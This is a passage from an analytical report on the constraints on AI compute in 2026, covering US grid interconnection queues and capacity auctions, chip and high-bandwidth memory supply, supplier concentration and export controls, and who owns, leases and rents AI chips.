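Most of these requests will never become data centres. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many as "phantom" loads from hyperscalers considering several sites for the same project. If a company files in five places and builds in one, engineers must still study all five, which delays everyone else. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* explains that the old process suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects.

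ERCOT has therefore started to study projects in batches. It left 362 projects out of the first batch because they lacked a qualifying study or a technical model. For each qualifying project, ERCOT will set how much power it can get in each year from 2028 to 2032, based on what the grid can safely carry. ERCOT expects to publish the final transmission plan for the batch in autumn 2027. This process rations power by project, so a company with ten projects can get ten allocations, and a developer can lease its finished site to whichever lab pays most.

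ERCOT publishes only totals, so its figures don't show who is in the queue. When the queue was a little over 200 GW, it included 80 projects of more than 1 GW each, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. Those projects therefore made up at least about two fifths of the demand.

### Too few plants for the peak

The grid operator PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, including the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. It holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of the capacity needed to meet PJM's reliability standard of no more than one shortage in ten years (PJM, 2026). The previous auction fell 6,517 MW short, and these were the first two in PJM's history in which the whole region missed the target. PJM blamed surging demand from data centres and problems in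 global supply chains.

New plants and upgrades added only 525 MW, less than half of what the Abilene campus alone should need. The total PJM bought rose by 3,733 MW, but much of the increase came from gas plants that PJM now counts as more reliable or that had stayed out of the previous auction.

The auction price reached the cap of $325 per megawatt per day, which PJM had set with federal regulators and the states' governors to protect customers. At that price, reserving capacity for a 300 MW data centre costs about $36 million a year. Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1, which is about that size, is up to $15 billion a year, over 400 times as much. AI companies could afford to pay much more for capacity, and the cap stops them from offering it in this auction. But a higher price would at first have gone mostly to the owners of existing plants, because a new plant that takes five years to connect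 can't supply power by 2028.

PJM still expects power plant capacity to exceed peak demand by 14.7% in 2028/29, so the auction shortfall does not necessarily mean blackouts. PJM describes the result as slimmer reserves and more risk.

### Whether the country has enough electricity

Gillett thinks the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but fails to deliver it where they need it. He blames queues that serve projects in order of arrival, regardless of value, and rules that give no credit to projects willing to cover their own power needs for short periods. SemiAnalysis sees a shortage of generation as well. By its measure, the capacity left after covering peak demand and reserves is already close to zero and turns negative by 2027.

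Gillett and SemiAnalysis can both be right, because Gillett's argument is mainly about energy and connections, while SemiAnalysis measures power at the peak. In the 110 GW example, the grid has no room for a data centre that requires full service at all times, but plenty for one that accepts brief cuts. SemiAnalysis is right about customers that require constant service, and PJM's auctions support its view, but Gillett has the better case for flexible customers. A training run can pause and resume from a saved copy, though a service that answers customers can't stop so easily.

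SemiAnalysis expects yearly additions of American data centre capacity to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. It estimates that the grid gains only about 15 GW of reliable capacity a year, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. The table's figures for the years between assume steady growth in both.

| Year | New data-centre demand (GW) | New reliable grid capacity (GW) | Share of demand the new capacity can't cover |
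|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 21 | 15 | 29% |
| 2027 | 30 | 16 | 47% |
| 2028 | 42 | 18 | 57% |
| 2029 | 59 | 19 | 68% |
| 2030 | 84 | 20 | 76% |

The last column is a minimum, since factories, electric cars and heating also need new capacity. Gramlich estimates that data centres account for only about half of the growth in electricity demand. These figures explain why SemiAnalysis expects well over half of new data centres from 2028 onwards to generate their own power.

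The weak point is SemiAnalysis's demand forecast. The additions in the table sum to 236 GW in five years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, projects that data centres will use nearly 12% of American electricity in 2030, about six times their share in 2018. If the country then uses about 4,500 terawatt-hours a year, 12% is an average of roughly 60 GW. Even if SemiAnalysis's new data centres drew only two thirds of their maximum on average, they alone would use about two and a half times that amount.

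Official forecasts are also unreliable. In April, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, published a preliminary forecast that peak demand in the state would reach 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the record. Most of that demand came from large users waiting to connect to the grid. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, raised its projection of ten-year growth in summer peak demand by 69% in one year, to 224 GW.

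Expectations about delays vary almost as much. Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, predicts that 50–60% of projects will take longer than the one or two years their owners hope for. Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of planned capacity to come online, according to Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026). SemiAnalysis calls headlines about delays overblown. Goldman's estimate and SemiAnalysis's view conflict less than they seem to, because the planned capacity includes phantom projects, which SemiAnalysis tries to filter out by tracking individual buildings.

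### Generating power on site

Behind-the-meter power is generated at the data centre's own site instead of drawn from the public grid. Most such projects burn gas, and the usual worry is that the makers of large gas turbines can't keep up with demand. GE Vernova, one of the biggest, reported that its backlog of gas turbine orders and reservations grew from 62 GW to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. By July 2026 the backlog was 116 GW, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

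Data centres have avoided much of this queue by using other machines. Companies such as Wärtsilä and Bergen Engines sell smaller gas engines, and Bloom Energy sells fuel cells. SemiAnalysis concludes that overcoming the limits at GE Vernova and Siemens proved "far easier than many had feared". SemiAnalysis was judging its own forecast that these smaller suppliers would grow, and it sells data on the industry, but their growth is real.

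Buyers other than AI companies have found the turbine shortage harder to avoid. By late 2025, developers had withdrawn about 35% of the gas plants proposed for a $9 billion Texas state fund, citing turbine shortages among their reasons. These plants would have served the public grid, so the shortage may continue for everyone else even if AI companies can avoid it.

Several developers plan Texas campuses that would generate more than 5 GW of their own power, because permits for on-site gas are easier to get there. SemiAnalysis considers only a few of these plans credible. ERCOT's connection process generally doesn't apply to a site with no link to the grid. Taking over an existing plant is harder, because state law requires that in an emergency ERCOT can still call on any plant that was running before September 2025, even if a data centre has since moved in next door. This rule doesn't apply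 to a new plant built alongside a data centre, so it favours companies that add capacity.

Self-supply also favours larger sites, because a site that relies entirely on its own machines needs spares in case some break down. With 50 MW turbines and enough spares to cover the loss of any two, a 1 GW campus needs 22 turbines instead of 20, which adds 10% to the cost. A 100 MW site needs four instead of two, which doubles the cost. With 10 MW engines, the 100 MW site needs 12 instead of ten, so smaller machines remove much of the disadvantage.

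### Rules and neighbours

Regulators are trying to connect data centres faster without passing the cost to households. In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to standardise how customers of 20 MW or more connect (White & Case). On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees, which don't include Texas's, to justify their rules for large loads or reform them within 60 days. The orders themselves didn't change any rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*).

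PJM had wanted to cut off large loads during shortages if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). According to RTO Insider, the commission had also turned down a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor about whether PJM could refuse large loads until it had enough capacity and transmission. These decisions left PJM with few ways to limit demand that its plants can't reliably meet.

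The six operators filed their proposals with FERC on 16 November. PJM's would study new plants and new large loads together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators emphasised flexible demand and rules for customers that bring their own capacity. A one-year review would be a big improvement on the current queue, but projects would still have to wait for transformers to be manufactured.

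Local politics can stop projects much more suddenly. On 3 August, the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, halted approvals until the state had audited every data centre that wanted to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Owners had to disclose their identity, finances, water use and effect on the community, or risk losing access (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The research firm BNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

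ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. By 18 November, state environmental regulators had begun to review permits again, as Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause delayed permits by months, far less than the usual wait for a grid connection. But developers had gone to Texas to avoid slow approvals elsewhere. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest groups of data centres, also voted to pause new applications, DCD reported.

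### Who can pay to avoid the queue

On-site generation turns a hard limit on electricity into an added cost, which favours companies that can pay it. If on-site power costs $50 per megawatt-hour more than grid power, a 300 MW data centre running all year would pay an extra $131 million. At the rent Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, each month of delay would lose the site's owner up to $1.25 billion, more than nine years of that extra cost. An owner that already has its chips would therefore have a strong financial reason not to wait for the grid.

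Any company that can afford $15 billion a year of compute can also afford an extra $131 million for power, so that cost gives the largest AI developer little advantage over the third largest. It matters more to a university, a small cloud company or a factory that earns far less from each megawatt. Electricity therefore seems more likely to keep the group of leading companies small than to let one of them get far ahead of the others.

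Upfront costs may be a bigger obstacle than running costs. A company has to reserve turbines years before it needs them and guarantee payments to utilities for plants that don't exist yet. Switch, a data-centre developer, arranged a letter-of-credit facility of several billion dollars in 2026 to back such promises. Since June, PJM has been matching large customers with generators for contracts that often last ten years or more. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that its owner would restart. A lab that starts up in 2027 will find much of the reliable supply already reserved.

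There is little public evidence on who holds these reservations. In October 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive said that hyperscalers accounted for about a third of paid turbine reservations, according to Particle News. That is a large share for a handful of companies, but utilities and other buyers held most of the reservations. Utility Dive reported that hyperscale data centres had also ordered $900 million of the company's electrical equipment since January, compared with $600 million in all of 2024. In November 2026, ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) named data centres as the main driver of the company's growing order book, so hyperscalers' share of reservations may have risen since.

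### A country with plenty of power

Electricity is easier to get in China than in the United States. China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States added about 49 GW of large-scale plants. More than four fifths of China's additions were solar and wind, which reliably supply much less than their rated capacity at peak demand, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

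Chinese labs still trail American ones by about seven months, though they should be gaining quickly if electricity were the scarcest input everywhere. American export controls keep them short of advanced chips. Suppose China has enough electricity for 200 units of compute but chips for only 50, while the United States has electricity for 100 and chips for 120. In this example, China can use 50 units and the United States 100. More power plants would not increase China's usable compute, while the United States could use 20% more if it connected its sites faster. But if China obtained or learned to make enough chips, it could quadruple its compute without more electricity, and the American lead would then depend on how fast utilities can build.

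## Chips, memory and the concentration of their suppliers

A data center with power earns nothing until its chips arrive, and in late 2026 chip makers couldn't fill orders even from customers that had the power. In October TSMC told investors that it had checked its customers' finances, building progress and electricity supply, and had sent a team to the United States to look at the sites. Demand still exceeded what it could make, and it expected 2027 to be tighter, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. TSMC had a reason to sound confident, since technology shares were falling that day on doubts about AI spending, but it also has a reason to check carefully, because it pays for idle factories if customers exaggerate their needs.

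### From a wafer to an AI chip

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on it, and the finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. TSMC and a few other manufacturers use them to make logic chips, which do the calculations, on processes with names such as 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre.

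While processors are being made, memory makers stack eight or twelve layers of memory into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply essentially all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the processors and memory stacks into one unit. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for chip on wafer on substrate.

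### Why new capacity is slow

SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Developing a new process as well brings the total to five to seven years. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, and that an extra 3-nanometre factory it announced in October will not start mass production until the first half of 2028. Meanwhile TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work.

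Packaging capacity grows faster. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more. The 200K wafers in the title is a monthly figure from market talk, not a company forecast.

Memory makers face the same construction times as TSMC, and newer memory also uses more silicon. Samsung expects the memory shortage to last into 2028, partly because its next generations of HBM need larger chips, so each wafer yields fewer of them (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030.

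Suppliers are also cautious by choice. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, Wei said he believed every customer's forecast, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If three customers each expect to win half the market, their orders add up to 150% of it. SK hynix is building the shells of new factories early, then opening the clean rooms in stages and bringing in machines as demand requires. This lets it respond faster to a boom and limits its losses in a slump, but leaves less capacity ready if demand jumps.

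A lack of money is not holding SK hynix back. According to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026), the company plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, more than TSMC's entire investment budget of $60–64 billion for the year.

### Memory as the tightest step

In July Wei said that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging method because customers who package their chips elsewhere still buy TSMC's wafers. By October the evidence suggested that memory was the constraint. SK hynix's customers wanted more than twice as much memory as it could supply, and the company described its memory as effectively sold out through 2029, counting both signed contracts and orders under negotiation (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

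Some customers are redesigning their products to use less memory. With 120 memory layers, a chip maker can build ten stacks of twelve or fifteen of eight. The shorter stacks can supply 50% more accelerators, though each accelerator holds a smaller part of an AI model. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that SK hynix says newer layers that store more data will make up for much of the loss. Customers would have little reason to cut memory if processors or packaging were running out first.

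The other steps are nearly as constrained as memory. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found in September that all three were in short supply, so a sudden increase in memory would help only until one of them became the limit.

Profits also point to memory. SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, while TSMC kept about 60% in the second quarter. SK hynix earned $62.8 billion in three months, and Samsung's chip division earned about $80 billion at the same exchange rate. Together, these profits equal about four fifths of what the hyperscalers were on course to invest in an average quarter of 2026, based on an estimate of nearly $700 billion for the year that Axios reported in April. The comparison overstates how much comes from AI, since memory also goes into phones and ordinary computers, but it gives an idea of how large the scarcity rent has become.

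AI companies can still increase their memory supply by outbidding those other buyers. SK hynix expects industry-wide sales of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, to grow by about 25% in 2027, while it expects the power that cloud companies have secured to more than double. TSMC said in July that rising component prices were already hurting consumer products. AI's share of the world's memory can therefore grow much faster than the total for a few years, just as the leading labs have increased their share of compute.

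### One index for the whole chain

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu measures concentration at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal-sized firms.

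| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

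The memory figure, 4,174, is the sum of the squares of 57%, 22% and 21% shares (3,249 + 484 + 441). When a source groups small firms together, Akimitsu leaves them out of the sum, so the index is a minimum. For packaging he squares only TSMC's 90%, which gives 8,100. If a single rival had the other 10%, the index would be 8,200.

The figures at the lower end of the scale are the least reliable. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter and leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, so the real market is probably more concentrated. The cloud figure measures revenue rather than chips. The memory shares are from 2025, and 권 and 박 mention an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But with only three suppliers, the index for memory can't fall below 3,333 however they divide the market.

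The index also doesn't measure scarcity. Packaging scores almost twice as high as memory, but memory makers earn higher margins. TSMC had a near-monopoly in packaging before the shortage and will probably still have one after it. In memory, demand changed while the number of suppliers stayed at three.

Akimitsu also applies the index to countries. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives an index of 9,804. For most of the minerals he examines, ore deposits are less concentrated than mining, and mining less than refining. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but does 93% of the processing. He concludes that this concentration comes mainly from decisions about where to build refineries, so governments could change it.

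The concentration of suppliers is hard to change because producers' costs fall as they gain experience, which gives them an advantage that resembles compounding. If each doubling of total past output cuts unit costs by 20%, a refiner that has produced 16 times as much as a newcomer has costs 59% lower. It can undercut the newcomer, win the next orders and gain still more experience. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all gave up producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. TSMC's long experience may protect it in a similar way, so it may have one of the more durable leads in the AI industry even though it trains no frontier models.

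### A higher price or no supply

Akimitsu concludes that the danger from a concentrated supplier is losing the input altogether, and that a higher price matters little. He starts from a standard result:

percentage rise in a product's cost = input's share of cost × percentage rise in the input's price

This is exact for small changes, and for large ones if the maker can't use less of the input. If gallium makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price adds only 0.9% to that cost, but the maker can't produce the chip without gallium.

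He makes a good case for minerals, but extending it to the whole supply chain goes too far. If memory is 30% of the cost of an AI server and its price triples, the server costs 60% more and every lab's money buys about 38% less computing. The profits of the Korean companies suggest that something like this has been happening.

However, a refusal to sell affects which lab pulls ahead more than a general price rise does, so Akimitsu is right to worry more about access here. If every lab pays the same higher price, each gets less compute but keeps about the same share. A supplier that refuses to sell to one lab lowers that lab's share and leaves more for its rivals.

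### What the suppliers have done with their power

Memory makers have used the shortage to raise prices, while TSMC has shown more restraint. TSMC's C.C. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of memory makers' 86% gross margin (TSMC's was 67.7%), but said his customers couldn't survive price rises of four or five times. TSMC has since become more assertive, according to supply-chain sources in Chen (2026), *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible rise that is modest compared with those in memory.

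A monopolist may limit its prices out of self-interest. TSMC's customers choose a manufacturer years in advance, and very high prices would encourage them to help a competitor. Samsung expects its number of 2-nanometre projects to more than double in 2026, and Elon Musk plans to build a chip factory called Terafab. TSMC is discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC runs the factory. If the talks succeed, Terafab would add to TSMC's supply instead of competing with it.

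Large buyers have tried to protect themselves by designing their own chips. Amazon's chip division has secured more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging to fall in 2027 as AMD's use grows (Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). These alternatives reduce buyers' dependence on Nvidia, but not on TSMC or the memory makers, because nearly all of them use the same factories and the same three suppliers of HBM.

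Long contracts limit suppliers' power over existing customers. SK hynix has signed with 14 companies, usually for five years, with prices that move within an agreed range. These contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung has signed ten large customers, is negotiating with ten more, and wants such contracts to cover 60–70% of its capacity in 2030. SK hynix requires deposits, which favours buyers with plenty of cash. A new lab can still get memory indirectly by renting servers from a company that has a contract.

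A company that controls a bottleneck can also refuse to supply its own rivals or its customers' rivals, a practice called foreclosure. TSMC sells no AI chips of its own, and SK hynix trains no frontier models, so neither has much to gain by denying supply to a lab. Google has a stronger motive, because keeping its TPU chips to itself could give Google DeepMind an advantage, yet it sells large numbers of them to Anthropic. The immediate income from selling to a rival can outweigh the harm of strengthening it, especially if the rival could buy from Nvidia instead.

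A chain of monopolies can reduce total output even when every company in it is willing to sell. Suppose buyers will pay 12 − Q for each of Q accelerators, and production costs nothing. A single company controlling the whole chain would make 6 accelerators and charge 6 each. If one monopolist instead sells an essential part to another, the first charges 6 per accelerator, and the second makes only 3 accelerators and charges 9 each. But if the factories can make only 2, both arrangements produce 2 at a price of 10, and only the division of profit differs. During a shortage, the suppliers' margins therefore mostly determine who gets the rent. Once capacity catches up, those margins could start to hold back the build-out.

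Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated steps, because the companies are abroad or the concentration belongs to a state. That is right about breaking up ASML or Chinese refining, but the law can reach foreign companies that fix prices. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. High prices caused by a real shortage are not a crime, though, so the law offers buyers little help unless the memory makers collude.

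### China without the best chips

Governments have refused sales more readily than companies have. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the fastest AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia had designed slower chips to stay within them, and added HBM in December 2024. The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from shipping EUV machines to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its policy by considering licences case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

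The export controls on China are the closest thing to an experiment on whether one missing input can stop a rival that has money, engineers and plenty of electricity. They restrict several steps of Chinese chipmaking at once. Without EUV machines, manufacturers can still print fine patterns by exposing a wafer several times on older machines, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. If a domestic chip ran at half the speed of a foreign one and each wafer yielded half as many good chips, China would need four times as many wafers for the same compute. The chips would also use more electricity per calculation, which matters less where power is plentiful. The controls also limit access to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that domestic accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend need.

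Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting computing capacity abroad. The original controls covered shipments of chips to China, so Chinese companies could still use Nvidia chips in data centres in South-East Asia. Rented capacity can be as good as owned capacity, but the companies renting it depend on owners who need to stay on good terms with the American government.

Despite the controls, Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months, partly because of distillation. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese developers released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025, and American developers released 68. The count weights every model equally, so it reflects how many Chinese developers work near the frontier, not how good their best model is. The count and the short lag together suggest that a shortage of chips has not kept Chinese labs from building strong models.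 The shortage probably does more to limit how many copies and experiments they can run. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, because less money or different priorities might also contribute to it.

China has tried the same tactic with gallium. It began to require export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. But Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, which contains gallium, and recover almost none of it. They could add the equipment to do so without opening a new mine, and companies in Australia, Canada, Greece and elsewhere have announced such projects. EUV machines are much harder to replace because only ASML sells them. American controls on chips can therefore probably last longer than Chinese controls on gallium, but they also give China a strong reason to develop its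 own machines and memory, whatever the cost.

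## Who owns compute, who uses it and who pays for it

Most AI chips go to a few very large buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The actual rise may have been slightly smaller, because Epoch AI's records omit Google's TPU chips from before 2023, and including them would raise the 2024 figure more than the 2025 one.

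Google owns about a quarter of the world's compute, equal to roughly 5 million H100s, almost 4 million of which is in TPUs. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, or about a million H100s. That is less than any one of the biggest American hyperscalers owns, and Epoch AI finds that the Chinese share has fallen over time. The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate of smuggling in 2024 was a little over 100,000 chips, so smuggling would have to be many times larger to raise the Chinese share much.

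Meta owns about a tenth of the compute, which leaves around 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Depending on how those three split it, the HHI for ownership is between 1,200 and 1,600. That is under the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market and far below the figures for memory or packaging.

### Who uses it

The ranking changes when one counts the compute a lab can use. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated this total for five labs, including compute for research, training and inference.

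| Lab | Main owners of its chips | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

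The five labs used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. If installation is slower and only 12 million were running, they used 51%, so their share was likely, but not certainly, under half. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18% if 16 million were running and 24% if 12 million were, close to Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 15% to 20%. Google DeepMind used less than a third of what its parent company owns. The compute that frontier labs don't use probably runs recommendation systems, image and video generators, scientific models, and the products of smaller developers.

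Only OpenAI has published its capacity over time. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power tripled each year while its compute quadrupled, because newer chips do more with each watt. A gigawatt powered about half a million H100-equivalents in 2023 and about 900,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a check that divides OpenAI's cloud bill, $16.3 billion in 2025, by rental prices. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the figure in the table.

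The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, or 74% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures can be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year and paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Anthropic's capacity can't be very small, because a single Amazon campus built for it in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by then.

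### Renting for five years or ninety days

Labs that own no chips usually rent them on multi-year contracts, and the price depends heavily on the contract's length. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what a megawatt of AI data centre earns its owner in a year.

| Commitment | Contract | Yearly revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | about $40 million |
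| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) | $22–50 million |
| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | over $20 million |
| 5 years | IREN with Nvidia | $18.2–18.7 million |
| 5 years or more | Nscale's average | $13.5 million |
| 5 years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7 million |

Jensen Huang puts the cost of building a megawatt of data center capacity at about $50 million. An owner renting it out at the short-term price recovers that in 15 months. IREN's contract with Microsoft brings in $48.5 million per megawatt over five years, slightly less than the construction cost, before running costs. Owners accept such terms partly because banks will lend against a long contract with a company like Microsoft. Some of the gap between the short-term and contract prices may also come from the date of signing, since rents rose so much in 2026.

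Anthropic leases Colossus 1 and part of a second site, Colossus 2, from SpaceX. The rent of up to $15 billion a year is more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, credits the rent from Anthropic and Google with making SpaceX's stock market listing in June possible. Anthropic and SpaceX can each end the lease with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could quickly lose a large part of its capacity, and SpaceX a large part of its income.

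Leases can change who uses compute much faster than construction can. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Based on end-of-2025 figures, moving them from SpaceX to Anthropic takes Anthropic from using 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceX to using 4.7 times as much, without any new chips. SpaceX planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so the gap may not last.

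Leasing between rivals is now common. Google rents from SpaceX and rents to Anthropic, and Meta has signed large contracts with Google and Oracle.

### How interchangeable the chips are

Models run better on some chips than others, so the value of a lead in compute can depend on who supplied the chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Sequoia Capital that DeepSeek shaped its models for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and that they run badly on Google's TPUs. Anthropic does almost all its pretraining on TPUs. Patel's explanation, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*, is that Anthropic's models are denser, meaning that they use more of their parameters for each word, while OpenAI's are sparser and suit Nvidia's chips.

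Counting chips in H100-equivalents can mislead, because the H100's large lead in peak speed doesn't always make it cheaper to use. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper from Ornn, which publishes prices for computing power, estimates the cost of generating a million tokens on rented chips at full use. On a sparse open model, the cost is $0.12 on Nvidia's A100 from 2020 and $0.27 on the newer H100. On a dense model, the two chips cost about the same, at $0.28 and $0.26. The ratio for the sparse model is rough because it combines tests by different companies on different software.

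The size and location of a cluster matter too. Thousands of chips with fast links between them can train a frontier model. The same number scattered over many small clusters can answer users' requests but can't easily train one. Location became more important in November 2026, when new American rules blocked Chinese companies from using advanced Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. Chinese labs can't simply replace the lost capacity elsewhere, but the chips can go to American customers.

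A company that rents out chips can switch between tenants more easily if the tenants run open models. On OpenRouter, 18 to 22 companies offer each of the most popular open models, and the most expensive charges 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. Only companies that OpenAI or Anthropic have authorised can run their closed models.

### What rents did in 2026

For most of the year, rents rose for chips of every age. On Ornn's index, the rent for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, more than doubled in six weeks in the spring, from $2.31 an hour to $4.95. In the month to early September, the H100's rent rose 22% on the same index, to $3.28 an hour, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that couldn't get enough new chips were apparently bidding for old ones. Even the A100's rent rose 20% between March and September. Customers went from renting 74% of listed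 A100 capacity to renting 90%, while the amount on offer grew by 13%.

In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100. SpaceX was offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

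But most prices rose in the same week. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported a 14.7% rise for the H200. The B300 is a newer Blackwell chip than the B200.

| Chip | Rent per hour, 7 September | Rent per hour, 28 November | Change | Ornn's fall from the autumn peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.95 | −10% | |
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.88 | +51% | 16% |
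| B200 | $6.75 | $9.52 | +41% | 9% |
| B300 | | $10.85 | | 24% |

The September prices are Ornn's, and the November ones are implied prices that may use a different method, so the changes are approximate. Still, much of the conflict disappears because the falls Ornn reported are from peaks in October and November, and the H200 and B200 remained far more expensive than in late summer.

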